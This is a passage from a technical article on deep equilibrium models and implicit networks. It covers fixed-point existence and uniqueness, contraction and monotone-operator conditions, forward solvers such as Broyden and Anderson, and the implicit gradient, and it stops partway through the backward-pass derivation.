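# Deep equilibrium models and other networks whose output is a fixed point

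## What it means for a network's output to be a fixed point

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) is a neural network built around one learned function. Given an input, the function takes a state, which is a vector of numbers, and returns another state of the same size. Most networks apply a set number of such steps and compute their output from the last state. A DEQ computes its output from a fixed point, which is a state that the function returns unchanged. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) named the model, gave it its standard form, and tested it on language modelling. The idea of training a network through its fixed point is about thirty years older.

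### From a stack of layers to a single map

An ordinary deep network is a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and passes each entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function σ (one common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers by zero). Layer $i$ computes

$$z_{i+1} = \sigma(W_i z_i + b_i),$$

starting from $z_0 = x$, the input. After $L$ layers the stack ends, and a last step turns $z_L$ into a prediction. The designer picks $L$ before training. Training then works backwards through the stack to find how the error depends on each weight, and for this it normally needs every intermediate state in memory, so a deeper network costs more memory to train.

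Many deep networks also have residual connections, in which each layer adds a correction to a shared state instead of replacing it, so that $z_{i+1} = z_i + F_i(z_i)$. We can then ask whether the corrections shrink toward zero with depth and, if so, what state the network approaches.

As long as every layer has its own weights, that question has no clean form, because every layer is a different function. Weight tying gives it one. A weight-tied network uses the same weights at every step of depth, so one can run it for six steps or six hundred without adding a parameter. This looks like a heavy restriction, but Bai and colleagues prove that in principle it costs little. Give each layer of an ordinary network its own slot in one long state vector. Then build a single large matrix that computes slot 2 from slot 1 with the second layer's weights, slot 3 from slot 2 with the third layer's weights,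 and so on, while the input feeds slot 1. After $L$ passes the slots hold exactly the states that the ordinary layers would have produced. The price is width, since the new state is as wide as all the old hidden layers together. (The proof concerns what a weight-tied network can represent. In practice Bai and colleagues train dense matrices, and nothing guarantees that training would find a solution like this one.)

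The construction also relies on input injection, which means feeding $x$ into every pass, not only the first. Without injection, $x$ sets only the starting state, and repeated passes can erase its effect.

With tying and injection in place, the whole network comes down to one function, the update map $f$, and the instruction to repeat it:

$$z_{i+1} = f(z_i, x).$$

In the simplest case, $f(z, x) = \sigma(Wz + Ux + b)$. In a language model, $f$ may be an entire transformer block, including self-attention, in which each position in the text uses information from other positions.

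### Fixed points, residuals and the Jacobian

A fixed point of the update map, for a given input $x$, is a state $z^*$ with $f(z^*, x) = z^*$. The smallest useful example has a single number as its state and no nonlinearity: $f(z, x) = 0.5z + x$, with $x = 1$. Starting from zero, the first few passes go like this:

| Pass | State $z$ | Size of $f(z, x) - z$ | Distance from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
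| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The states converge to 2, which is a fixed point because 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2. A ten-layer version of this network would output about 1.998. Solving $z = 0.5z + 1$ gives 2 directly, without computing any layers.

The third column is the fixed-point residual, the size of $f(z, x) - z$. It is zero exactly when $z$ is a fixed point, and here it halves at every pass. With a real network we have to rely on the residual, because computing the distance to a fixed point requires already knowing the fixed point. In the example the distance is always twice the residual, but if the factor 0.5 were 0.99, the distance would be a hundred times the residual, and a state that barely changes in one pass could still be far from the fixed point.

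Fixed-point residuals are easy to confuse with residual connections. The two are related, because if the update map has the form $z + F(z, x)$, its fixed-point residual is the size of the correction $F$. But a network can have residual connections in every layer and still be far from a fixed point.

A fixed point of $f$ is also a root of $g(z) = f(z, x) - z$, meaning a value of $z$ where $g$ equals zero. Numerical analysts have many methods for finding roots, of which applying $f$ repeatedly is the most obvious.

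How a state responds to a small change depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the update map with respect to the state. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the new state changes as the $j$-th number of the old state changes. In the example the Jacobian is the single number 0.5, so the error halves with each pass. A map can also have a fixed point that repeated passes don't reach. With 1.5 in place of 0.5, the map $1.5z + 1$ has a fixed point at −2, but the passes from zero give 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2021) likewise notes that when the slope is above one, repetition may diverge or oscillate even though the fixed point exists and another method can find it.

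The example also shows that input injection makes the fixed point depend on the input, since the fixed point is $2x$. If the injected term were removed, so that $f(z) = 0.5z$, and the input were supplied only as the starting state, the iteration would converge to zero for every input.

An ordinary feedforward network also fits the definition. In the slot construction, slot 1 depends only on the input and each later slot only on the one before it, so the state reaches an exact fixed point within $L$ passes and pass $L + 1$ changes nothing. Pineda (1987), in *Generalization of Back-Propagation to Recurrent Neural Networks*, observed of his own networks that when no unit feeds back to an earlier one, the forward pass is a direct method of calculating the fixed point. The interesting cases are therefore networks with loops, where parts of the state depend on each other and no order of evaluation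 solves the equation in a single sweep.

### The deep equilibrium model

A layer that returns a fixed point is one kind of implicit layer. An explicit layer is defined by the sequence of operations that produces its output, while an implicit layer is defined by conditions that its output has to satisfy, as the 2020 NeurIPS tutorial *Deep Implicit Layers* explains. For example, "the positive number whose square is 9" describes 3 without saying how to find it. Layers whose output solves an optimization problem are also implicit layers.

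A deep equilibrium model's fixed point is a state $z^*$ that satisfies $z^* = f(z^*, x)$. The solver used to search for this state can be any root-finding procedure, and a read-out function turns the state into a prediction. Two solvers that reach the same fixed point give the same output, however many steps each took. The model's definition doesn't include a number of layers, although the number of solver steps still affects how much compute the model uses.

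For a text of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the state contains one vector per position, and the solver has to find a fixed point for all of them together. Each iteration updates the whole text at once, so the repetition is through depth. Older recurrent language models instead step along the text, taking in a new word each time.

Bai and colleagues came to this design by asking what happens in the limit as one layer is repeated more and more times. Other groups had reported weight-tied sequence models, which repeat a layer in this way, that were competitive with the best untied ones. Bai and colleagues tested trained versions of TrellisNet, their own weight-tied network of convolutions along the text, and a universal transformer, which is a transformer with tied weights. On randomly chosen test sequences of length 100 to 800, they followed the internal activations to greater depths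 than normal. The activations tended to converge in both models, but the transformer's usually oscillated around the fixed point, and root-finding methods located that point much more easily than applying more layers did.

This is weak evidence for a general law, and Bai and colleagues claim the behaviour only for certain classes of update map. Both architectures contain parts that keep the state within bounds (a gated activation in TrellisNet, layer normalization in the transformer), which probably helps. The oscillation also complicates the usual description of a DEQ as an infinitely deep network. That description seems fair for TrellisNet, but if a stack keeps oscillating around $z^*$ however deep it gets, its output has no limit, and the solver returns a fixed point of the layer that is not the output of an infinitely deep stack.

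### Ancestors

Fernando Pineda and Luis Almeida independently extended backpropagation to networks with loops in 1987, under the name recurrent backpropagation. In Pineda's network, each unit's activity decays over time while signals from other units and a constant external input push it up or down. During training, the network runs until its activities stop changing, which means it has reached a fixed point. The training procedure then compares the output units' values with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to move the fixed point towards the target. Pineda tested the method on a small problem, exclusive-or (output 1 if exactly one of two input digits is 1), and the looped network missed the best solution in only one of 480 trials.

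In *Backpropagation in Perceptrons with Feedback*, Almeida (1989) reviews his own version, in which one observes the outputs only once the network has reached a stable state. The existing alternative was to unfold the loop in time and train the resulting long feedforward network. Almeida objected that this requires essentially unlimited memory in each unit. Saving memory was again a main argument for the DEQ in 2019.

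Neither man could prove that a looped network with arbitrary weights settles. Both assumed that it does for the derivation, and reported that it nearly always did in their simulations. *Generalization of Backpropagation to Recurrent and Higher Order Neural Networks*, a companion paper by Pineda, points out that one can construct weights for which the network oscillates, but treats this as a special case. The assumption may have been reasonable for networks of a few units, but the oscillating transformers of 2019 suggest that it does not automatically hold for larger ones.

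The method was then little used. *Reviving and Improving Recurrent Back-Propagation* (Liao, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to its strong assumptions, and notes that practitioners settled for unfolding a network over a limited number of steps. One exception was graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph until the values stop changing. Scarselli and colleagues (2009) tried to ensure that these networks reach a resting state by making the update a contraction, a map that brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. Liao and colleagues revived the method for networks that receive one unchanging input, and tested it on tasks including associative memory and document classification. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they build on this earlier work. They present as new the use of equilibrium as a general replacement for depth, with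 modern architectures such as the transformer and at a scale where the results compete with those of layered networks.

Almost at the same time, El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Deep Learning*, reached a similar model from the direction of optimization and control. In the letters used above, their model consists of two equations:

$$z = \phi(Az + Bx), \qquad \hat{y} = Cz + Dx,$$

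where φ is the nonlinear function, the four matrices hold the parameters, and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. All of the network's wiring sits in $A$. If $A$ has non-zero entries only above its diagonal, the network is feedforward and one can solve for the state entry by entry, from the last to the first. Other patterns allow cycles, and then the first equation may have no solution, or several, which is why El Ghaoui and colleagues devote much of their paper to conditions on $A$ that rule this out. *The Extrapolation Power of Implicit Models* (2024) counts DEQs as a special case of this formulation. One could as well say the reverse, since $\phi(Az + Bx)$ is itself an update map. The two lines of work differ more in what they ask of the map than in what they mean by a solution: El Ghaoui and colleagues wanted guarantees first, while Bai and colleagues took architectures that already worked and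 looked for their fixed points.

### Resting states and end points

Equilibrium models are easy to confuse with neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018. Both replace a stack of layers with a single learned function and use a numerical solver for the forward computation. In a neural ODE, the learned function gives the state's velocity. The state starts at a given point, usually an encoding of the input, and moves for a set time. The output is the state at the end of that time, whether or not it has stopped changing.

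The scalar example shows the difference. Suppose the state moves at speed $f(z, x) - z$, which is $1 - 0.5z$. If the state starts at 0, the output is about 0.79 when read at time 1 and about 1.26 when read at time 2. If it starts at 1, the output at time 1 is about 1.39. An equilibrium model with the same $f$ returns 2 in every case, because 2 is the only state where the speed is zero.

A neural ODE's output depends on its starting state and stopping time, but under ordinary smoothness conditions its path exists and is unique, so there is always a definite output. Bai and colleagues concede that a DEQ has no unique trajectory and no guarantee of convergence. However, its solver can take any route that ends at the fixed point, and training can ignore the route. Pineda's network obeys a differential equation but is still an equilibrium model, because its output is read only after it comes to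 rest, so the difference between the two designs is not simply continuous versus discrete time.

So far we have discussed networks designed to have a fixed point as their output. The weight-tied stacks that Bai and colleagues examined drifted towards one even though their training did not require it. This raises the first of two questions, which is whether ordinary deep networks, and looped language models that apply one block several times and then stop, also approach fixed points without being designed to.

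The second question is whether a network built to converge is literally an optimizing system or only metaphorically one. Almeida showed that if the connections between units are symmetric, his network always lowers an energy function, a single number computed from the state, until it settles at a local minimum. This looks much like optimization. Most equilibrium models lack this symmetry, and when they do settle, no known quantity decreases as they do so.

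## When a fixed point exists, is unique and attracts nearby states

The output of a deep equilibrium model is well defined only if its update map has a fixed point. For an arbitrary update map $f$ there are four separate things to check. Does a fixed point exist? Is it the only one? Does plain iteration, meaning repeated application of $f$, return to it from nearby states? And can the solver that the model actually uses find it? For the earlier example, $0.5z + 1$, the answer is yes each time, which makes it easy to run the questions together. Other maps of a single number pull them apart:

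| Update map | Fixed points | Plain iteration from 0.1 | Newton's method from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5z + 1$ | 2 | converges to 2 | reaches 2 in one step |
| $-2z + 3$ | 1 | diverges | reaches 1 in one step |
| $\tanh(2z)$ | −0.9575, 0, 0.9575 | converges to 0.9575 | converges to 0 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z + 1)$ | none | diverges | alternates between −1 and 0 |

Newton's method looks for a root of $g(z) = f(z) - z$. It replaces $g$ by its tangent line at the current state and moves to where that line crosses zero. For the last map in the table, $g$ has no root, because ReLU never returns a negative number and $2z + 1$ is larger than $z$ for every nonnegative $z$.

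### Brouwer's and Banach's theorems

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point for any continuous map from a solid cube or ball into itself. In one dimension, if a continuous function $f$ maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, then $f(z) - z$ is at least zero at the left end and at most zero at the right end, so it must equal zero somewhere in the interval.

The entries of $\tanh(Wz + Ux + b)$ always lie between −1 and 1, so this map sends the cube with those bounds into itself, and by the theorem it has a fixed point whatever its weights are. The theorem also applies to a continuous transformer block that ends in layer normalization, which keeps the output within fixed bounds. ReLU has no upper bound, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

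Brouwer's theorem does not give the number of fixed points or a way to find one. If $f$ can stretch distances, a method that only evaluates $f$ may need a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the dimension of the state, even to reach a small residual.

Banach's theorem asks for more and gives more in return. Suppose $f$ is a contraction, so that for some $r$ below one and all states $u$ and $v$,

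$$\|f(u, x) - f(v, x)\| \le r\,\|u - v\|.$$

Then $f$ has exactly one fixed point, and plain iteration converges to it from every starting state, with each pass multiplying the distance to it by at most $r$. Each step of the iteration is at most $r$ times as long as the one before, so the lengths of all the steps add up to at most $\|z_1 - z_0\|/(1 - r)$. Because this sum is finite, the iterates converge to a limit, and because $f$ is continuous, that limit is a fixed point. It is the only one, because the distance between any two fixed points is at most $r$ times itself and so must be zero.

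The same sum gives a bound on the error at any state:

$$\|z - z^*\| \le \frac{\|f(z, x) - z\|}{1 - r}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, this gives the factor of two from the first scalar example. A small residual gives no such bound unless we know an $r$ below one.

*On the Theory of Implicit Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, 2021) studies a linear equilibrium model whose repeated layers always converge. Its update map is $\gamma S z + \phi(x)$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, $\phi(x)$ is a fixed encoding of the input, and $S$ is a trainable matrix with positive entries and columns that each sum to one. Multiplying a vector by $S$ cannot increase the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If we measure distance by that sum, each pass multiplies the distance between two states by at most $\gamma$, so Banach's theorem applies.

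A contraction has a unique fixed point, but a map need not be a contraction to have one. For example, the map $-2z + 3$ doubles every distance and has exactly one fixed point. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato and Iiduka, 2026) therefore goes too far when it states that a unique solution is guaranteed only if the map is a contraction.

### A local test for attraction

Suppose the state is a small displacement $\delta$ away from a fixed point. Each pass approximately multiplies the displacement by the Jacobian $J$ at the fixed point, so after $k$ passes it is about $J^k\delta$. The powers $J^k$ shrink to zero exactly when the spectral radius of $J$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below one, and the fixed point then attracts nearby states. If the spectral radius is above one, some displacements grow. If it is exactly one, this approximation can't determine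 whether the fixed point attracts nearby states.

An attracting fixed point can look repelling at first. Take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Jacobian with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, but successive passes turn the displacement (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), (10, 0.25) and (7.5, 0.125), after which it continues to shrink toward zero. Anyone who stopped after two passes would conclude that the network was diverging. An ordinary feedforward network in slot form is the extreme case, because all the eigenvalues of its Jacobian are zero however large its weights are.

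The function $f(z) = -2z + 3$ has slope −2 at its fixed point, 1, so the test predicts that the point repels nearby states. Plain iteration from 0 gives 3, −3, 9, −15, and the distance from 1 doubles at every pass. Newton's method, applied to $g(z) = f(z) - z = -3z + 3$, finds the point even though it does not attract the iterates of $f$. Because $g$ is a straight line, it coincides with its own tangent, and the first step lands on 1.

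Taking only part of each step also works here and needs less computation. If the new state is the average of $z$ and $f(z)$, the slope becomes −0.5, and the states run 0, 1.5, 0.75, 1.125 and so on towards 1. The averaged map has the same fixed point as $f$, but it is a contraction.

The map $\tanh(2z)$ fails in a different way, because it has three fixed points. Its slope is 2 at 0 and about 0.17 at ±0.9575, so 0 repels nearby states and the other two points attract them. Plain iteration converges to 0.9575 from 0.1 and to −0.9575 from −0.1, but Newton's method converges to 0 from 0.1. The output therefore depends on the starting state and the solver.

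The effect is more serious with an injected input. If the map is $\tanh(2z + x)$ and plain iteration starts from zero, changing the input from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the output from about −0.96 to about 0.96. *Deep Equilibrium models for Poisson Imaging Inverse problems via Mirror Descent* (2025), a paper on image reconstruction, therefore treats the starting state as part of the model's definition.

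A repelling fixed point can still have no other fixed point right next to it and move smoothly as the input or the weights change. *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models* (2025) uses the implicit function theorem to show that both properties hold if the slope at the fixed point is not 1 or, with more dimensions, if no eigenvalue of the Jacobian equals 1. All three fixed points of $\tanh(2z)$ meet this condition, including the repelling one. The condition is local, so it does not determine whether there are other fixed points further away.

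### Well-posed weights

Every input has its own fixed point, so checking them all after training is impractical. One can instead restrict the weights so that the failures cannot occur. El Ghaoui and colleagues define a matrix $A$ as well-posed for a nonlinear function φ if the equation $z = \phi(Az + b)$ has exactly one solution for every vector $b$. The input enters only through $b$, so a model with well-posed weights has exactly one state for each input. When the state is a single number and φ is ReLU, every $A$ below 1 is well-posed. If $A$ is above 1, the equation has two solutions for negative $b$ and none for positive $b$.

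For larger matrices, they give a test that a computer can run. It applies to functions such as ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, which act on each entry separately and never increase the difference between two inputs. Let $|A|$ be the matrix whose entries are the absolute values of the entries of $A$. Because $|A|$ has no negative entries, it has a real eigenvalue at least as large as the absolute value of any other, called the Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue. If this eigenvalue is below one, $A$ is well-posed and plain iteration converges. This is because, after one pass, the entry-by-entry absolute differences between two states are at most $|A|$ times the old ones. After $k$ passes, they are at most $|A|^k$ times the original differences, and this bound goes to zero as $k$ grows.

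A simpler and stricter test is that the absolute values in each row of $A$ sum to less than one. Training can enforce this easily because the matrices that pass it form a convex set. With ReLU, the row test doesn't limit a model's predictions any more than the eigenvalue test does. El Ghaoui and colleagues show that rescaling the entries of the state turns any model that passes the eigenvalue test into one that passes the row test and makes the same predictions.

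*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) still applies the eigenvalue test, in this case to controllers with internal feedback, which must produce exactly one response to each measurement. All feedforward networks pass the test with an eigenvalue of zero, and some networks with loops also pass.

However, the test is conservative because taking absolute values discards the signs. The map $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2z + 3)$ fails it because 2 is greater than one, although −2 is well-posed for ReLU. Any test that also guarantees convergence of plain iteration must reject this map, since plain iteration from 0 alternates between 3 and 0 forever. *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (2021) derives a less restrictive condition from a measure of the matrix that keeps the signs of its diagonal entries.

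El Ghaoui and colleagues prove that combining two well-posed models in sequence or in parallel gives another well-posed model, but if they are connected in a loop, the result may not be well-posed. For example, $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2z_2 + 1)$ and $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ are each well-posed on their own, since each computes its output directly from its input. Connected in a loop, they reproduce the map in the last row of the table, which has no fixed point.

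### Monotone operator networks

A design can also give up plain iteration and ask only for a unique fixed point that some known solver is sure to reach. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, did this for the update map $\sigma(Wz + Ux + b)$. Their condition is that for some positive number $m$ and every vector $v$,

$$v^\top (I - W)\,v \ge m\,\|v\|^2.$$

In words, moving the state in any direction moves $(I - W)z$ at least partly in the same direction. Mathematicians describe such an operator as strongly monotone. Winston and Kolter note that many layers satisfy the condition at the start of training, but that $W$ normally leaves the permitted region as training proceeds. They therefore write the matrix as

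$$W = (1 - m)I - A^\top A + B - B^\top$$

and train $A$ and $B$, which can be any matrices at all. To see why this works, substitute it into the condition. The numbers $v^\top B v$ and $v^\top B^\top v$ are equal, so the two $B$ terms cancel and what remains is

$$v^\top (I - W)\,v = m\,\|v\|^2 + \|Av\|^2,$$

which is never less than $m\|v\|^2$. Conversely, every $W$ that satisfies the condition has this form, so the parametrization excludes nothing that the condition allows.

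The condition allows at most one fixed point. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are both fixed points for the same input, and let $d = u - v$. The vectors going into σ then differ by $Wd$, and those coming out differ by $d$. Functions like ReLU and tanh never decrease and never have a slope above one, so each entry of $d$ is no larger in magnitude than the matching entry of $Wd$ and doesn't have the opposite sign. Multiplying $d$ and $Wd$ entry by entry and adding up gives $d^\top W d \ge \|d\|^2$, or equivalently $d^\top (I - W)d \le 0$. But the condition makes $d^\top (I - W)d$ at least $m\|d\|^2$, so $d$ must be zero.

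The solver supplies the proof that a fixed point exists. Operator splitting treats the linear part of the equation and the nonlinear part in turn. In its simplest version, forward-backward splitting, the step for a ReLU network is

$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big((1 - \alpha)z + \alpha(Wz + Ux + b)\big).$$

Setting α to 1 gives plain iteration, and a smaller α gives the partial steps that made the iteration for $-2z + 3$ converge. The linear part multiplies the squared distance between two states by at most $1 - 2\alpha m + \alpha^2 L^2$, where $L$ is the most that $I - W$ can stretch a vector. This factor is below one whenever α is less than $2m/L^2$. Since ReLU doesn't increase distances, the whole step is then a contraction, and by Banach's theorem it has a fixed point, which is also the fixed point of the original map. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2z + 3)$, both $m$ and $L$ are 3, so any α below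 2/3 works.

Winston and Kolter trained their networks with a faster method, Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which alternates between solving a linear system with the matrix $I + \alpha(I - W)$ and applying the nonlinearity. It converges for every positive α. The method requires inverting the matrix, which they made practical for convolutional networks by using the fast Fourier transform.

Winston and Kolter's experiments also show that a solver can fail even when a unique fixed point exists. On a large trained model, forward-backward splitting failed to converge for any α above 0.125. That range includes plain iteration, which therefore would not have found the network's only fixed point. They also tried to train standard DEQs of the same structure with Broyden's method, the solver used in the original DEQ, both with unrestricted weights and with the monotone parametrization. All runs diverged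 within the first few epochs (passes through the training data), even with 300 solver iterations allowed.

On image classification, the 2020 networks were compared with neural ODEs, which Winston and Kolter considered the only other implicit-depth models with a guaranteed unique solution. The best results for models of similar size (about 170,000 parameters for the first two datasets and 84,000 for the third) were:

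| Dataset | Monotone network | Augmented neural ODE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 74.0% | 58.9% |
| SVHN (digits from house numbers) | 92.4% | 83.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% | 98.2% |

Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.4 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for the augmented neural ODE. A monotone network with a million parameters, trained with shifted and mirrored copies of the images, reached 89.0% accuracy. These were good results for a model guaranteed to have a unique fixed point, but neural ODEs were a weak baseline, and Winston and Kolter claimed only to have narrowed the gap to ordinary deep networks.

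### What the guarantee costs

Part of the cost follows from the uniqueness argument. Repeating it with two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ gives

$$\|z^*(x) - z^*(x')\| \le \frac{\|U\|}{m}\,\|x - x'\|.$$

There is thus a limit on how fast the fixed point of a monotone network can change as its input changes, and the limit is the same for all inputs. This is useful when a small disturbance in an image should have only a small effect, but it is a handicap when the right answer changes steeply in some places.

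Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, show that the handicap comes from the uniform limit on the contraction factor, not from contraction itself. They consider update maps that are contractions in the state, with a factor that may vary with the input and come arbitrarily close to one. The rate at which the maps change with the input must also be bounded, though the bound may grow with the size of the state. The fixed points of such maps can express exactly the locally Lipschitz functions, meaning those whose rate of change is bounded near each input but not necessarily overall.

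Their example is the function $1/x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, which becomes infinitely steep near zero. The update map

$$f(z, x) = z - \eta(xz - 1), \qquad 0 < \eta < 1,$$

has no steep part, and its fixed point is $1/x$. Each pass multiplies the error by $1 - \eta x$. With η at 0.5, the error halves in one pass when $x$ is 1, but takes about 140 passes to halve when $x$ is 0.01. The steepness that the update map lacks has turned into extra iterations. (The result shows that a suitable map exists for each such function. It doesn't show that training would find it.)

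In this map the input multiplies the state, which it can't do in $\sigma(Wz + Ux + b)$. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) applies this idea by having small feedforward networks compute the weights from the input, in a form that guarantees a unique, attracting fixed point for a continuous-time version of the network. With 134,000 parameters, the model reached 78.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without augmented images, against 74.0% for the monotone network with 172,000. With augmentation it reached 82.3%, about the same as a monotone network with 854,000 parameters. So some of the accuracy lost in 2020 was due to the particular design. These models are all small, however, and neither comparison shows how much accuracy a guarantee would sacrifice at the scale of a competitive network.

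Sato and Iiduka measured the cost on a larger model. They started from the multiscale DEQ, an image model from 2020 whose state holds the image at several resolutions, and limited how much each operation can magnify a difference. For instance, they removed the division by the standard deviation from the normalization step, because dividing by a number close to zero can magnify differences enormously. Multiplying the limits together gives a bound $L$ on the whole update map (a different quantity from the $L$ above), and any $L$ below one guarantees a contraction. All the models have 10 million parameters, and the solver could take at most 18 iterations:

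| Model on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Average solver iterations at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Original multiscale DEQ | 93.23% | 18.0 |
| Modified, $L = 14.43$ | 93.73% | 15.5 |
| Modified, $L = 1.0$ | 91.44% | 4.8 |
| Modified, $L = 0.03$ | 90.47% | 2.0 |

Only the last model has the guarantee, since $L = 1.0$ is on the boundary. Its accuracy is 2.8 percentage points below the original's, and it trains 4.75 times as fast. But its bound of 0.03 is so strict that after two passes, less than a thousandth of the initial distance to the fixed point remains, so the model is nearly a network of two tied layers. The bound also overstates the magnification, because it assumes the worst case for every operation at once. When Sato and Iiduka lifted the limit on the convolutions in the $L = 1.0$ model, the solver needed fewer iterations and accuracy rose to 91.94%. A tighter bound might therefore give the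 guarantee with a smaller loss of accuracy.

### What a model returns at the iteration limit

The model in the first row of that table has no guarantee. Its solver was set to stop once the residual fell below a thousandth of the size of the state, or after 18 iterations. It averaged 18.0 iterations, so practically every run hit the limit without meeting the tolerance.

Solvers commonly stop when the residual falls below a tolerance or when they reach a step limit, as *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) describes. A solver that reaches the limit first returns either the last state it computed or the one with the smallest residual, depending on the implementation. That state is the result of a finite procedure with tied weights and is generally not a fixed point. It depends on the starting state, the solver and the limit, so two solvers can give different outputs even if the map has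 only one fixed point.

For an unconstrained map, a small residual doesn't show that the state is close to a fixed point, though it may be. The map $f(z) = z + 0.0005$ has no fixed point, but its residual is 0.0005 everywhere, so a solver with an absolute tolerance of 0.001 would accept any state. High accuracy isn't evidence of convergence either. The original multiscale DEQ classified 93% of the test images correctly even though its solver kept reaching the limit, because training adjusts the weights to whatever state the solver returns.

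## How the fixed point is computed and trained through

Training a deep equilibrium model requires solving two equations for every batch of examples. The forward pass finds the fixed point $z^*$. The backward pass finds how the error at $z^*$ depends on the weights by solving a second fixed-point problem, which is linear. Both solvers normally stop at an approximate answer, and much of the practical trouble with these models comes from inaccuracies in those answers.

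### Solvers for the forward pass

Plain iteration stores only the current state, but it takes many passes to converge when the spectral radius of the Jacobian is just below one.

For a state with many dimensions, Newton's method replaces the tangent line of $g(z) = f(z, x) - z$ by a linear approximation whose slopes are the entries of $J - I$. Each step is then

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - (J - I)^{-1} g(z_k).$$

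Close to the fixed point, a few steps are usually enough, but the Jacobian is difficult to invert because it is so large. In a language model that Bai and colleagues trained in 2021, the state for one text contains about 110,000 numbers, so the Jacobian has about 12 billion entries. The time needed to invert a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its width.

Broyden's method, the solver in the original 2019 experiments, replaces the inverse by an estimate $B$ and corrects it after each step. Suppose the last step changed the state by $\Delta z$ and changed $g$ by $\Delta g$. If $g$ were linear, the true inverse would turn $\Delta g$ back into $\Delta z$. The correction makes the estimate do the same:

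$$B \leftarrow B + \frac{(\Delta z - B\,\Delta g)\,\Delta z^\top B}{\Delta z^\top B\,\Delta g}.$$

Multiplying the new $B$ by $\Delta g$ gives exactly $\Delta z$. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so the solver can store those two vectors instead of the full matrix. After 30 steps it stores 60 vectors, or 6.6 million numbers for the model above.

Bai and colleagues start from $B = -I$, which makes the first full step identical to plain iteration. For the map $f(z) = -2z + 3$, starting from 0, the first step goes to 3, and $g$ changes from 3 to −6. The corrected estimate is $3/(-9) = -1/3$, and the second step goes to $3 - (-1/3)(-6) = 1$, which is the fixed point. Plain iteration would have gone from 3 to −3 and then to 9.

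Anderson acceleration keeps the last few states and the outputs of $f$ at those states. At each step it finds weights that sum to one and make the weighted sum of the differences $f(z_i, x) - z_i$ as short as possible. The next state is the sum of the outputs with the same weights. In the example, the differences at states 0 and 3 are 3 and −6, which cancel with weights 2/3 and 1/3. The outputs are 3 and −3, so the next state is 1. Finding the weights is a small least-squares problem however large the state is. *JFB* (Wu Fung, Heaton and colleagues, 2021) cites a report by Gilton, Ongie and Willett that Anderson acceleration found the fixed point faster than plain iteration or Broyden's method in image reconstruction. The ranking may differ for other models.

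In 2019, Bai and colleagues scaled the solver's stopping tolerance with the square root of the text length $T$, presumably because the norm of $g$ grows that way when every position contributes a similar amount. For 150 tokens, the forward tolerance was about 0.00012 during training and 0.12 at test time. They found that a limit of 30 Broyden steps was enough for competitive results on texts of 75 tokens, but that too loose a tolerance quickly ruined the predictions.

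Batching and text length both affect how efficiently the fixed point can be computed. A graphics processor solves a whole batch together, so the solver runs until the slowest text converges, even if the others converged earlier. For texts of more than about 1,000 tokens, Bai and colleagues recommend solving one stretch at a time. This gives the same fixed point because later tokens can't influence earlier ones in these models.

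### The implicit gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights of the update map. Changing a weight changes $f$, and this moves the fixed point. To find out how far it moves, differentiate both sides of $z^* = f(z^*, x)$, remembering that $z^*$ on the right also depends on $\theta$:

$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} + J\,\frac{dz^*}{d\theta}.$$

Here $\partial f/\partial\theta$ is the effect of the weights on one application of $f$ with the state held still, and $J$ is the Jacobian at $z^*$. Collecting the unknown terms on the left gives

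$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}.$$

The inverse exists as long as no eigenvalue of $J$ equals 1.

We can check the formula on the scalar map $f(z) = az + x$. With $a = 0.5$ and $x = 1$, the fixed point is $z^* = 2$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $a$, with $z$ held fixed at $z^*$, is $z^* = 2$, and $(1 - a)^{-1}$ is also 2, so the formula gives 4. Differentiating the fixed point $x/(1 - a)$ directly gives the same value, $x/(1 - a)^2 = 4$. Raising $a$ from 0.5 to 0.501 moves the fixed point from 2 to about 2.004.

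Training needs the derivative of the loss $\ell$, a single number that measures the error of the prediction. By the chain rule, this is

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = u^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}, \qquad u^\top = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z^*}\,(I - J)^{-1}.$$

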